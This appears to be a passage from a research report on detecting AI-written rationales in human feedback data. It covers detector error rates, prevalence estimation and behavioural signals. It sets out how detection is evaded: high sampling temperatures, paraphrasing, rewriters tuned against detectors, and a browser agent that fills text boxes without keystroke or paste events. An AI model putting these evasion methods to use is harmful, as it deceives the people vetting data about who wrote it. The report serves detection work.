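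| Human text | Pangram | GPTZero | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions essays (applicants with at least one flag) | 0.3% | 0.8% | Isley and colleagues |
| Passages by established authors | 0% | 0% | Epoch AI |
| Academic abstracts | 0% | 0% | Karr and colleagues |
| RAID texts | 0% | 0% | *Synthetic Sources?* |
| Six genres, threshold of 0.5 | 0% | 0.7% | Jabarian and Imas |
| Amazon reviews under 50 words | 1.9% | 3.0% | Jabarian and Imas |
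| Restaurant reviews under 50 words | 2.5% | 3.3% | Jabarian and Imas |

The true rate of wrongful flags could still be above zero, because these samples are small. No flags in 306 abstracts is compatible with a rate of up to about 1%, and no flags in 495 passages is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.6%, or somewhat more because each author supplied several passages. Not all commercial detectors do this well. Originality.ai flagged 19 of Epoch AI's passages, 16 of them fiction.

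These results are hard to reconcile with a strong reading of Smirnov's claim, because the same detectors also caught nearly all of the AI text. Epoch AI found that Pangram missed none of the 297 passages generated with simple prompts to three frontier models, and GPTZero missed two. One possible explanation is that commercial detectors seldom encounter text from unfamiliar models, since the companies can retrain them whenever a model comes out. Pangram also says that it repeatedly retrains on difficult human texts to reduce false positives. This resembles the one remedy Smirnov found helpful, labelled examples of formal human writing, but on a scale he couldn't match. There is little direct evidence for either explanation, because the companies don't publish their training data.

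The false positive rate also depends on which verdicts count as AI use. GPTZero and Pangram can both return a "mixed" verdict for text that is part human and part AI. Isley and colleagues found that GPTZero's false positive rate per essay rose about tenfold when they counted mixed and less confident verdicts as AI use. A developer who wants to catch partial use might be tempted to do the same.

### Labellers who use writing tools

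Many labellers write a rationale themselves and then run it through a spellchecker, a grammar tool or a chatbot. If the text is short, even a spellchecker can change a perplexity-based detector's result. For example, if a 30-token explanation contains a typo with a surprisal of 12 and the corrected word has a surprisal of 2, fixing it lowers the mean surprisal by 0.33. That is most of the average gap between human and machine passages in Janga and Zhan's 200-token test, which was 0.46.

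Professional editing by people affects detectors differently. Park and colleagues compared each document with the version that the editing service returned, which held the author and content fixed. Editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate from 25.2% to 31.6% and lowered that of MAGE, a supervised detector, from 16.7% to 7.6%. The rate for Binoculars barely changed. Heavier editing tended to produce larger shifts, although the amount of editing explained at most 4% of the variation. A labeller's careful second draft could therefore look more or less machine-like, depending on the detector.

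Polishing by a chatbot has a far larger effect on commercial detectors. Karr and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to improve the prose of their 2013–2015 abstracts. Pangram then flagged 64.4% of them and GPTZero 37.6%, both up from zero. The instructions asked for more natural prose and required at least some changes, so the editing went beyond correcting grammar. An earlier study of letters to a dermatology journal found a similar effect. *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection* (Du and Koga, 2025) describes its results: detectors classified 97% to 100% of the original letters as human, but flagged 75% to 85% after ChatGPT had polished them. Shue, Jairath and Hu, who worked on the study, add in *Response to “ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and artificial intelligence detection”* (2025) that the rate was similar whatever the author's language background.

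Zero-shot detectors are less sensitive to this kind of rewriting. At a 1% false positive rate, Binoculars flagged 15.1% of the human texts that models had rewritten in Perrone and Romano's benchmark, and Fast-DetectGPT flagged about twice as many. The most accurate commercial detectors are therefore the most likely to wrongly flag a labeller who polishes their writing with a chatbot.

Whether these flags are errors depends on the project's rules and on what the developer wants to know. A model chose some of the words, but a person may still have compared the two responses.

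Translation is probably riskier than polishing, because the software chooses nearly all the words. A labeller might judge two responses carefully, write the reasons in Polish and have a chatbot translate them into English. Karr and colleagues raise this concern for students, but neither they nor the other studies here tested it.

Tool use also complicates comparisons between groups of labellers. In 2025, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69.3% of the international applicants in Isley and colleagues' data, and from 38.6% of the domestic ones. Since the groups showed no such gap before ChatGPT, most of the difference is probably real AI use. More flags among second-language labellers may likewise reflect more polishing and translation, rather than a biased detector or more invented judgments.

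### Experts hired to write well

Developers increasingly pay lawyers, doctors, scientists and programmers for feedback, and expect clear, correct, professional prose from them. An open classifier whose threshold was set on casual web text could flag a large share of that work. Smirnov estimated that, to avoid being wrongly flagged, the formal essays would have to be rewritten in a style less typical than up to 76% of human writing, which for an expert would often mean writing worse.

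Pangram and GPTZero seem fairly unlikely to wrongly flag a long demonstration in formal prose. Less is known about short explanations, because the tests on texts under 50 words covered only about 160 human passages, all of them reviews, blogs or news, and no one has published a false positive rate for experts' preference explanations. If that rate were 2%, an honest expert who wrote 200 explanations would receive four false flags on average. If errors were independent, 98% of such experts would receive at least one.

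As with pooled rationales, though, the errors are unlikely to be independent. An expert with an unusually regular style might be flagged dozens of times while others are never flagged. The expert's field may also matter. Pangram flagged 2.1% of chemistry abstracts and 26.6% of theology abstracts from 2023 to 2025. It flagged none in either field from 2013 to 2015, so theologians may have started using chatbots more than chemists did, but Karr and colleagues could not check this.

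## What do temperature and paraphrasing do to detection?

Polishing can change the statistics of a person's text so that it looks machine-written. Temperature and paraphrasing change the same statistics in model-written text, and can make it look more human or more machine-like, depending on the models and detectors involved.

### How temperature changes a score

At a given position in a text, let S be a token's surprisal under the generating model at temperature 1. If the software draws the token at temperature T, the expected surprisal E[S] changes with T at the rate

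dE[S]/dT = Var(S) / T²

where both the mean and the variance are those at temperature T. A variance can't be negative, so raising the temperature never makes tokens more predictable on average. With the three-word example from earlier, and one model both generating and scoring, a 25-token text has an expected Fast-DetectGPT score of 1.9 at temperature 0.5, 0 at temperature 1 and −1.7 at temperature 2. Human texts tend to score around 0, so text generated at temperature 2 would look less machine-like than most human writing. Longer texts can drift further as odd tokens accumulate.

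Smirnov found that his ELECTRA detector's mean score for model-written text fell from 0.92 at a low temperature to 0.07 at a high one. Of 100 model-written samples that the detector had caught, 86 passed as human-written after he raised the temperature.

Higher temperatures might also make text less formal, which could lower the score regardless of typicality. Smirnov therefore varied temperature and formality separately in 102 texts of matched length. Depending on the detector, typicality affected the score 2.6 to 8.6 times as much as formality did. This is good evidence that typicality is the main cause, although the sample was small.

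At very high temperatures, the detector flagged the text again. A simple perplexity threshold wouldn't do this, because surprisal keeps rising with temperature. Smirnov attributes the result to the text becoming atypical in a different way. ELECTRA was also originally trained to spot words that another model had swapped into a text, which may help it flag incoherent text, where many words don't belong. A reviewer would probably reject such an incoherent rationale anyway.

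### A detector that tolerates changes in temperature

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Learn-to-Distance*, tested temperature on a different kind of detector. Theirs has a model rewrite a text four times and measures how far the rewrites are from the original. A model's text should change less than a person's, because it already resembles what a model would write. The distance between a text x and a rewrite x̃ is

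d(x, x̃) = |ℓ(x) − ℓ(x̃)|

where ℓ is the mean log-likelihood under a language model that they trained to make these distances small for machine text and large for human text. Suppose a machine text has an ℓ of −1.6 and its rewrites −1.5, while a human text has −2.7 and its rewrites −1.7. The average distances are 0.1 and 1.0, and the detector flags the text with the smaller one.

Zhou and colleagues generated text at six temperatures from 0.01 to 1.0. They trained the detector on text from three of them (0.2, 0.6 and 0.8), tested it on the other three, and then swapped the two sets. The detector's AUROC was nearly the same as when the training and test temperatures matched.

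This is compatible with Smirnov's result. Zhou and colleagues tested whether a detector needs to know the temperature in advance, and they stopped at 1.0, where a model samples from its unaltered probabilities. Smirnov continued to higher temperatures, which make text more surprising, and reached some at which it became incoherent. A rewrite-based detector might also fail at those temperatures, but nobody has shown whether it does.

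Detection also depends on whether a model samples its text randomly or decodes it greedily, always taking the most likely token. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, ran nine detectors on unaltered text that 11 models had generated in both ways. Every detector did best on a greedily decoded set and worst on a sampled one. Binoculars had an AUROC of 1.000 for greedily decoded text from ChatGPT but 0.430 for sampled text from MPT, an older model. This gap of 0.570 is about three times the largest loss Binoculars suffered when text was deliberately altered, though some of it comes from differences between the two models. A score below 0.5 is plausible for an untuned model because its freely sampled text can be less predictable than human writing.

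### Can a labeller change the temperature?

Ordinary chat apps generally don't let labellers set the temperature. The provider chooses it, and usually only people who call a model from their own software can change it. At least one model doesn't allow this even with developer access. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, set a temperature of 0.8 for one of Google's Gemini models but had to use the default for GPT-6-Luna, which doesn't accept a temperature.

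Asking a chatbot for a more casual or unusual answer changes the prompt, not the temperature. The answer may be less predictable, but the software still draws each token with the provider's settings.

Temperature matters for feedback data mainly because the developer doesn't know what temperature was used to generate any model-written text. Testing a detector on text generated at an arbitrary temperature may give a misleading detection rate. A better test would use text from the chat apps that labellers use, at their default settings.

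### What ordinary paraphrasing does

Anyone with a chatbot can paraphrase text. Krishna and colleagues showed in 2023 that paraphrasing could defeat the detectors of the time, and paraphrasing became a standard test of robustness. Later results are mixed.

*Triospect* (Bao, Rong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what a text conveys, its content, from how it conveys it, its expression. Paraphrasing mostly changes the expression, which is also what a perplexity score mostly measures. But the new wording comes from a model too, so the text takes on the paraphraser's predictability in place of the original model's. Paraphrasing could therefore make the text more predictable if the original came from an untuned model that sampled freely, or less predictable if it came from a heavily tuned assistant.

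Shill and Nandi tested this on 720 machine texts and 1,440 human texts from RAID, using the paraphraser from the 2023 study. The table shows six of their nine detectors. They set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of unaltered human texts. Fast-DetectGPT used the small model GPT-Neo for scoring. Lastde is a zero-shot detector that treats a text's token probabilities as a time series.

| Detector | AUROC, original | AUROC, paraphrased | TPR, original | TPR, paraphrased | Paraphrased human texts flagged |
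|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.854 | 0.935 | 74% | 68% | 14% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.828 | 0.913 | 69% | 59% | 20% |
| Lastde | 0.840 | 0.814 | 41% | 18% | 1% |
| Mean log-likelihood | 0.752 | 0.693 | 21% | 6% | 0% |
| RADAR | 0.874 | 0.857 | 24% | 21% | 3% |
| RoBERTa | 0.724 | 0.814 | 23% | 19% | 7% |

AUROC rose for five of the nine detectors, three of them versions of Fast-DetectGPT, but all nine caught fewer machine texts at the fixed threshold. Both can happen because paraphrasing made the machine texts' scores more alike. Suppose half the original machine texts score far above any human text and the other half score like human text. The AUROC is 0.75, and the detector catches about 50% of machine texts at a 1% false positive rate. Suppose paraphrasing then moves all the machine scores to around two standard deviations above the human average, with half the spread of the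 human scores. The AUROC rises to 0.96 because nearly every machine text now outscores most human texts, but only 26% of machine texts pass the 1% threshold.

The last column of the table shows another problem. When Shill and Nandi paraphrased the human texts as well, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT flagged 14% and 20% of them at thresholds meant to flag 1%. When both human and model texts were paraphrased, the detectors' AUROCs fell to 0.81 and 0.73, below the figures for unaltered text. Much of the apparent improvement therefore came from detecting the paraphraser's output, whether a human or a model had written the original.

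A smaller test used 100 human texts, 100 machine texts and paraphrased versions of the same machine texts. Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.95 on the originals and 0.96 on the paraphrases. As a defence, Shill and Nandi then tried scoring five new paraphrases of each text instead of the text itself. This reduced the AUROC to 0.81 for the originals and 0.77 for the texts that had already been paraphrased.

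The scores from this last step show that paraphrasing by a model doesn't always make text look more machine-like. The mean for machine texts fell from 4.56 to −0.50, slightly below the −0.24 of the untouched human texts. The paraphrases in the main test evidently kept high scores, and different paraphrasers or settings could explain the difference.

### Light and heavy rewriting

Supervised detectors also respond differently to light and heavy rewriting. Baidya and colleagues took 200 ChatGPT answers for each of two question sets and had a small Qwen model rewrite them lightly, then rewrite the results more heavily. They used five classifiers trained on ChatGPT text to compare both versions with human answers.

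Light rewriting made the answers easier to detect in nine of the ten pairings of classifier and question set. Baidya and colleagues suggest that the small model added patterns of its own to ChatGPT's. Heavy rewriting lowered AUROC below its original value in eight of the ten. On the first question set, RoBERTa then flagged 91% of the answers, down from 100%, and DistilBERT, a smaller classifier, flagged 67.5%, down from 99.5%.

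Their averages suggest that heavy rewriting moved some scores from near 1 to near 0, although they conclude that it moved scores towards the uncertain region around 0.5. After heavy rewriting, BERT flagged 87.0% of the answers in the first set and gave them all a mean score of 0.870, compared with 91.0% and 0.907 for RoBERTa and 67.5% and 0.661 for DistilBERT. We would expect such a close match if most answers still scored near 1 and the rest had dropped to near 0. If many had drifted to the middle, the means would probably be further from the shares flagged. So the classifiers were probably confident about most of the answers they got wrong, and a developer who sent only uncertain cases to a reviewer would miss them.

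Some of the high detection rates are also less useful than they seem. ELECTRA gave the human answers in the first set a mean score of 0.41, so a threshold of 0.5 would probably flag many of them as model-written.

Zhou and colleagues tested their rewrite-based detector on machine text that another model had paraphrased. AUROC stayed the same or rose on news and fell only slightly on Wikipedia text and stories. An earlier rewrite-based detector, which uses a fixed distance, did much worse after paraphrasing. But Zhou and colleagues report only AUROC, and Shill and Nandi's results show why that may not be enough.

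Basani and Chen describe DivEye, their detector based on variation in surprisal, as robust to paraphrasing. Its classifier could help by learning which of its nine statistics remain useful. But measuring variation over the course of a text is not enough to make a detector robust. Lastde also uses the order of token probabilities, but it is not trained on labelled examples, and its detection rate fell by more than half when Shill and Nandi paraphrased the text.

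### Rewriting tuned against a detector

An ordinary paraphraser chooses wording by its own probabilities, without regard to a detector's score, so it can raise or lower that score. Developers can also train a rewriter against a detector by rewarding it for low scores. Such a rewriter tends to change whatever the detector measures, including features that ordinary paraphrasing leaves alone. Shill and Nandi cite work in which a rewriter trained this way reduced the average detection rate to 0.1% at a 1% false positive rate.

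Such tuning can still leave traces that a different detector picks up. Wang and colleagues studied an open rewriting model meant to make AI text sound human. They took 92 passages of US government prose, had other models restate them in a stereotypical AI style, and then ran those versions through the rewriting model. The table shows how well each detector separated the human originals from the AI-style versions and from the final rewrites. Jev is a general-purpose model that assigns probabilities to possible answers to a question, in this case who wrote the text.

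| Detector | AUROC, AI-styled version | AUROC, after the rewriting model |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| RADAR | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Binoculars | 0.54 | 0.65 |

The rewriting model made the text harder for Jev and RADAR to detect but easier for the two perplexity-based detectors. A developer who ran both kinds would therefore be harder to fool than one who relied on only one. But none of these detectors was good enough to use alone. At a 5% false positive rate, Jev caught 57% of the final versions, Fast-DetectGPT 20% and Binoculars 8%. With a threshold of 0.5, Jev also labelled 24% of the human originals as AI.

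On the 38 passages that 2026 models had restated, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT scored 0.37 and 0.39 before the rewriting model was applied. In most pairs, they ranked the AI-styled version as more human than the original. Wang and colleagues ruled out line breaks as the cause but could not explain the result. The AI-styled versions follow the content of human texts and use a deliberately exaggerated style, so we can't infer from these scores how well the detectors would work on a chatbot's own answer.

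Triospect is another method for detecting disguised text. It uses a language model to write two versions of a text, one that keeps mainly the content and one that keeps mainly the expression. It then scores the original and both versions with an existing detector such as Fast-DetectGPT and combines the three scores. The content score should change less when someone disguises the wording. Bao and colleagues report that this improved AUROC by 22.3% over a strong baseline on texts altered by people, commercial tools or language models.

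In principle, the content score could also help with feedback data by separating labellers who polished their own reasons from those who had a chatbot invent them. But it would probably help little with preference explanations, because two sentences that name the better response and give a reason are already close to a summary. Reducing them to their content would leave almost the same text.

### What rewriting does to facts

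Wang and colleagues also checked whether commercial rewriting services preserved facts. They used outputs that a public leaderboard had collected in October 2026, when 11 services each rewrote the same 33 AI-written texts. A program compared the numbers, dates, names and quoted phrases in each rewrite with those in its source.

Twenty of the sources contained at least one such detail. Each service changed or dropped at least one detail in 35% to 65% of them. Quoted phrases were changed or dropped most often, but many were terms or sample wording, so changing them may not have made the text false. When only numbers and names are counted, the services altered between 11% and 58% of the texts that contained any, and 10 of the 11 services altered at least a fifth.

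The program wrongly flagged some changes and missed others. An AI system that audited a sample judged that 26 of the 31 flags were correct. The program also missed changes in what a number referred to. One rewrite changed advice to rest two or three days before an event into advice to rest the day before, and the program missed it because the number 2 appeared elsewhere.

Services that evaded detection better tended to preserve fewer details, but with only 11 services this could be chance. Seven commercial detectors gave the services' outputs average probabilities of being human that ranged from 0.13 to 0.96. The correlation between a service's average probability and how much detail it preserved was −0.46.

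In feedback data, these errors could do more damage than the change of style. Suppose a rationale correctly states that Response 1 gives the wrong year, and a rewriting service changes the year it quotes. The rationale now describes an error that the response doesn't contain, and a reward model trained on it would learn from a false critique. A developer can catch some of these errors by comparing the numbers, names and quotations in a rationale with the two responses on file. Such errors matter regardless of who wrote the rationale, which this check doesn't reveal.

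### Copying, editing and disguise

Typicality is most useful against labellers who paste in a chatbot's answer unchanged. In the benchmark by Perrone and Romano, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT each caught over 90% of text that a model wrote directly, at a 1% false positive rate, while RADAR caught 66.8%. After the same model rewrote its own text, Binoculars still caught 83.0% and Fast-DetectGPT 78.3%. A labeller who asks a chatbot to reword its answer therefore gains fairly little.

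Those rates would be lower for most rationales, because short texts are harder to detect even before editing. When Shill and Nandi cut texts to 50 words, Fast-DetectGPT's true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate fell from 72% to 32%. Binoculars' rate held steady, but other studies found poor results on short texts, so a developer shouldn't rely on that finding.

The effect of editing by hand is harder to assess because none of these studies had labellers edit a chatbot's rationale. Their edits would usually replace words that are more probable under a language model with less probable ones. In Shill and Nandi's test of automated word substitution, Binoculars' detection rate fell from 74% to 30%, RADAR's from 24% to 16%, and RoBERTa's from 23% to 17%. A labeller who corrects a chatbot's explanation or adds a detail from the response could also make the text harder to detect without meaning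 to hide anything.

Detectors' results differ much more when a chatbot has edited text that the labeller wrote. In Perrone and Romano's benchmark, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars missed most such texts, and RADAR caught only 12%. But Zhou and colleagues' detector separated such texts from untouched human writing with an AUROC of 0.94 to 1.00 across three models, three genres and three kinds of rewriting, compared with 0.51 to 0.93 for Binoculars on the same texts. The right detector for a project therefore depends on whether labellers may use a chatbot to polish their writing.

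Disguising model-written text takes effort or money, so it probably appeals least to labellers who use a chatbot now and then to save a few minutes. Labellers who rely on one for most of their work have more reason to do it, especially if they could lose their job for being flagged. Since a few heavy users seem to produce most of the contamination, even a small number of people who disguise their text could account for a large share of what detectors miss.

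However, if a chatbot chose the rating, paraphrasing the rationale to sound more human doesn't change that rating. Paraphrasing therefore doesn't affect methods that look only at ratings and the rated responses, though they may have other limits.

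## How should a detector's score be used when a dataset is cleaned?

Suppose a developer has 10,000 rationales and a detector with a TPR of 37.1% and an FPR of 5%. Jiang and colleagues measured those rates for Binoculars on RAID, with Qwen3 as the scoring model. If a model wrote 2,000 of the rationales (20%), the detector flags 742 of them and wrongly flags 400 of the 8,000 that people wrote. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 742/1,142, or 65%. It misses the other 1,258 model-written rationales.

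If a model wrote only 5% of the rationales, precision drops to 28%, because the same detector has fewer model-written rationales to catch and more human ones to flag by mistake. The table repeats the calculation for SPADE, which caught 84.0% of machine text on the same benchmark at the same FPR. The last column shows how much of the dataset would still be model-written if the developer dropped everything flagged.

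| True share | TPR | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision | Missed | Share left after dropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 37.1% | 742 | 400 | 65% | 1,258 | 14.2% |
| 5% | 37.1% | 186 | 475 | 28% | 314 | 3.4% |
| 1% | 37.1% | 37 | 495 | 7% | 63 | 0.7% |
| 20% | 84% | 1,680 | 400 | 81% | 320 | 4.0% |
| 5% | 84% | 420 | 475 | 47% | 80 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 84% | 84 | 495 | 15% | 16 | 0.2% |

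If 1% of rationales were model-written, which is close to the rate in the Prolific chat histories, even SPADE would flag about six human-written rationales for every model-written one.

When contamination is rare, precision depends mostly on the FPR. If 5% of the dataset is model-written, more than doubling the TPR from 37.1% raises precision from 28% to 47%, while keeping the TPR at 37.1% and cutting the FPR to 1% would raise it to 66%. A stricter threshold alone can't achieve this because it also lowers the TPR, so the developer would need a better detector or other evidence.

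### Estimating the share without accusing anyone

A developer can estimate how many rationales are model-written without deciding which ones. Rearranging the earlier equation for the flag rate gives

share = (flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the first case, the detector flags 1,142 of 10,000 rationales, or 11.42%. The estimated share of model-written rationales is (11.42 − 5) / (37.1 − 5) = 20%, which is correct even though the detector misses most of them and a third of its flags are wrong. Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen adjustment, after a 1978 paper on screening tests.

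The accuracy of the estimate depends on the error rates used to calculate it. Suppose the detector's FPR on these labellers is 8%, but the developer assumes 5%. A dataset with no model-written text would have a flag rate of 8%, and the formula would estimate that 9.3% of it was model-written. If the real FPR were 3%, the estimate for a clean dataset would be −6.2%, and the developer could at least see from the negative value that something was wrong. With a TPR of 84%, assuming 5% when the real FPR is 8% would produce an estimate of 3.8%.

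*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) analyses the same problem for social media posts and concludes that the false positive rate (FPR) is the main source of error when violations are rare. The error it adds, relative to the true share of violations, grows roughly as the FPR divided by that share. With an FPR of 5% and a true share of 1%, false alarms add almost five times the true share to the flag rate.

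A detector's false positive rate on a benchmark can be very different from its rate on other data. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) set detectors' thresholds to flag 1% of human text in public test sets, then ran them on web pages captured before 2022. An open version of Pangram flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones. These were almost certainly false positives, because the commercial Pangram 4 flagged only two of the 20,100 early pages it checked, and neither was among the 1,593 that the open version had flagged. They therefore estimated separate false positive rates by language, text length and type of site. A developer cleaning feedback data could estimate separate rates by language, subject and type of feedback.

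A wrong TPR also distorts the estimate. If the developer assumes 84% and the real figure is 37.1%, a true share of 20% is estimated as 8.1%. The assumed TPR could be too high if labellers use newer chatbots than the benchmark covers, or if the detector was trained on text from the benchmark. When Visokay and colleagues excluded test sets related to the open detector's training data, its measured TPR on fully AI-generated English text fell from 89.9% to 72.5%. Using the higher figure would have understated the share of AI text by roughly a fifth.

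Even accurate methods leave a lot of sampling error. The standard error of the estimate is approximately

√(Var(flag rate) + share² × Var(TPR) + (1 − share)² × Var(FPR)) / (TPR − FPR)

where each variance measures the uncertainty in that rate. Suppose the developer measures the FPR on 200 rationales that people certainly wrote, and the TPR on 200 from chatbots. With a true share of 20%, the standard error is 4.5 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 11% to 29%. Nearly three quarters of the variance comes from the FPR. Collecting 2,000 known human rationales instead would cut the standard error to 2.6 points. With only 200 and a true share of 5%, the developer couldn't rule out that the dataset is clean.

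### An estimate from word frequencies

Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, estimate the share without classifying any individual text. They treat a collection of peer reviews as a mixture, in which the probability of a sentence x is

(1 − α) P(x) + α Q(x)

The probability of a sentence x in the collection is (1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x), where P(x) is the probability that a person writes it, Q(x) is the probability that a model does, and α is the share of model-written sentences. The estimate of α is the value that makes the whole collection most probable, which is found by maximising the sum of the logarithms of these sentence probabilities.

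The method uses adjectives because P and Q can't be measured for whole sentences. It counts how often each adjective appears in sentences from reviews that predate ChatGPT, and in reviews that a model wrote from the same instructions. P(x) is the product, over all the adjectives, of the human probability that each one is present, if x contains it, or absent, if it doesn't. Q(x) is the same product with the model's probabilities.

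With a single adjective, the method reduces to the Rogan–Gladen formula. Suppose "clear" appears in 10% of human sentences, 40% of model sentences and 16% of the sentences under investigation. Then α, the estimated share of model-written sentences, is (16 − 10) / (40 − 10), or 20%. One common word is a very poor detector for a single sentence, but the full method uses a large vocabulary and thousands of sentences.

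Liang and colleagues tested the method on mixtures with a known share of model-written text. The error was below 1.8 percentage points for a later year of the conference whose reviews they had trained on, and below 2.4 points for other conferences. The best classifier they tried had errors of 6.2 and 11.2 points. The estimate barely rose when ChatGPT corrected only the typos and grammar of human reviews, but the method counted reviews as model-written when a model had expanded them from short outlines. This distinction would be useful to a project that allows spellchecking, though an expanded outline may still contain the labeller's own judgment.

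The method can also go wrong when the human text changes. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Elazar and Antoniak, 2026) applied it to titles and abstracts of computer science papers from 2020 to 2022. The method estimated a model-written share of 13.1% for review papers and 1.9% for the rest, although Pangram flagged none. Comparing the two groups without checking older papers would have suggested that review authors used models far more. Elazar and Antoniak corrected later estimates separately for each group with the Rogan–Gladen formula. For review papers from 2025, the corrected estimate was 28.2%, whereas Pangram flagged 43.3%.

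To use the method on feedback, a developer would need rationales known to be written by humans under the same guidelines, and would have to give several chatbots those guidelines and the same response pairs. The result could show that one subject or language deserves a closer look, but it couldn't identify individual rationales to remove.

### Pooling flags by labeller

Suppose each labeller wrote 30 of the 10,000 rationales, and the developer investigates anyone with at least six flags. An honest labeller expects 1.5 flags at an FPR of 5%. If errors were independent, the probability of six or more would be

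Σₖ₌₆³⁰ C(30, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95³⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.003

or about 0.3%. A labeller who used a model for every rationale would expect 11 flags at a TPR of 37.1%, and would reach the cut-off almost 99% of the time. Pooling therefore seems to turn a weak detector into an excellent one. It works much less well on occasional users. A labeller who used a model for six of the 30 rationales would reach the cut-off only about 10% of the time.

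The 0.3% figure is calculated as if every honest rationale had the same 5% chance of a false flag. But a labeller's writing habits recur across all 30 rationales, so that chance can differ between labellers. Suppose 90% of honest labellers have a false-positive rate of 2.5%, and the other 10%, perhaps the most formal writers, have a rate of 27.5%. The average is still 5%, but at least six flags would go to 87% of the second group, and so to about 9% of all honest labellers.

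Consider a project with 285 honest labellers and 15 who use a model for everything. If errors were independent, one honest labeller would be above the cut-off, along with the 15 who use a model. With the uneven rates, 25 honest labellers would be above it, so most of the people above the cut-off would be innocent.

No one has published how false positives cluster among paid labellers. Visokay and colleagues found that they cluster within websites, probably because the detector reacts to a template that a site repeats on many pages. A labeller's habits might have a similar effect. Clustering also makes the estimate of the false positive rate less precise, since 200 known human rationales from ten people contain much less information than 200 from different people.

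A developer can avoid the independence assumption by setting the cut-off from the flag counts of labellers who worked under observation. Measuring a rate of 0.3% with any confidence would take a few hundred such people. A developer can also compare each labeller's flag rate at home with their rate in a supervised session. If someone has eight flags in 30 rationales at home and about the same rate under supervision, the cause is probably their style. If the flags disappear, model use is more likely, although people may also write less carefully when they are in a hurry.

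### Keystrokes, pasting and time

Evidence other than the detector's score helps because its errors may be unrelated to how someone writes. If models wrote 5% of the rationales, one flag from the detector raises the probability that a model wrote a given rationale from 5% to 28%. A second, equally informative sign would raise it to 74% if its errors were unrelated to the detector's.

A second detector can sometimes provide this. On 1.77 million English pages from before 2022, the open Pangram detector and Binoculars both flagged 5,278 pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their false alarms were unrelated. Pangram is a supervised classifier and Binoculars relies on perplexity, so it makes sense that their errors overlapped no more than chance would predict. A second detector from the same company would probably add less.

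Most of the researchers Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed relied on other signs. The table shows why the 44 who had observed model use suspected it.

| Sign | Researchers who reported it |
|---|---|
| AI-like writing style | 64% |
| Unusually fast completion | 64% |
| Overly fluent or generic answers | 43% |
| Similar answers from several workers | 32% |
| Markup formatting | 32% |
| Resemblance to known model output | 30% |
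| The worker disclosed it | 20% |
| An automated detector | 11% |

The evidence that fast completion indicates model use is weak. In the prevention experiment described below, workers who admitted using a model took 21.9% less time than the others. In the drone survey by Xu and Malkin, suspected users took longer (a median of 607 seconds against 372), but the difference was not statistically significant. Switching windows and waiting for a chatbot take time, and people who don't use one may still rush.

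Finishing faster than a person could is better evidence of model use than finishing quickly. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* flagged anyone who took less time than a person would need when reading at 400 words a minute and typing at 80. For a task that involves comparing two 280-word responses and writing a 110-word explanation, that limit would be about 2.8 minutes. This check would miss someone who uses a chatbot but waits a few minutes before submitting.

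Pasting is more informative, but a developer needs to know what the labeller pasted. In Xu and Malkin's data, 30.7% of participants copied or pasted something at least once, so Xu and Malkin looked for repeated pasting and for outside text of at least ten words. Veselovsky and colleagues compared pasted summaries with the abstracts they summarised. Thirteen summaries shared less than 10% of their text with the abstract, and the classifier labelled ten of those as model-written. Labellers often quote the responses they judge, so a feedback project should also separate text copied from the task from text pasted from elsewhere. Even outside text might be the labeller's own writing, composed in a word processor.

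Traces left by copying can sometimes identify a text's source. One of Xu and Malkin's participants pasted the words "Ask ChatGPT", which appear when a user selects text in the app, and deleted them before submitting. In 2023, text copied from ChatGPT in a certain way ended with four extra line breaks. Such traces are strong evidence when they occur, but they disappear when the software changes.

Other signals were less useful. Suspected model users switched tabs more often, but a rule based on tab switches missed many of them and flagged many others. The number of mouse clicks was almost the same in both groups. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) recommends logging more detail, such as the time between keystrokes, how long each key is held down, backspace use and the mouse's path, which it argues are hard for AI agents to imitate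 consistently. When Xu and Malkin tested browser agents in February 2026, Claude's agent filled in text boxes without producing any keyboard or paste events. This evades a paste detector, but a completed box with no keystrokes is itself suspicious.

None of these logs can show whether a labeller read a chatbot's verdict on a phone and then typed their own version of it.

### Why reviewers for OpenAI projects can't use detectors

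According to an internal document that Cox obtained, reviewers of OpenAI contractors' work must not use GPTZero or any other detection tool because "they are not reliable." Reviewers can't use AI for their own work either, including Grammarly and AI translation. They must "judge the overall pattern, not one clue", and they may not tell contractors why they suspect them of using AI, since that would make AI use easier to hide. They look for signs such as repeated words, AI-style punctuation like too many em dashes, and very fast work.

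The blanket claim that detectors are unreliable is hard to reconcile with GPTZero's low error rates on long human texts in independent tests. It is more reasonable for short explanations, where those rates are higher and much less certain. The ban also stops reviewers from treating a detector's score as proof. But the instructions replace a detector, whose error rate could be measured, with reviewers' judgment, and nobody seems to have measured how often that is wrong. One contractor says people post examples in group chats to ask whether they are AI, and the answer is usually yes. An honest contractor who often uses em dashes might struggle to contest a suspicion that the reviewer isn't allowed to explain.

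Human judgment picks up some of the same cases as other evidence. Two raters in the drone survey read each participant's answers without seeing the behavioural data, and 80% of the participants they suspected had also shown suspicious pasting or admitted using a model. The raters did not suspect 11 others who had shown either sign, and six of the people they did suspect had shown neither. Nobody knows whether the raters were right in those 17 cases.

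It would be sensible for reviewers to record a verdict before they see a detector's score. They could then treat the verdict and the score as separate evidence, and the developer could find out how often the two differ.

### Preventing model use in the first place

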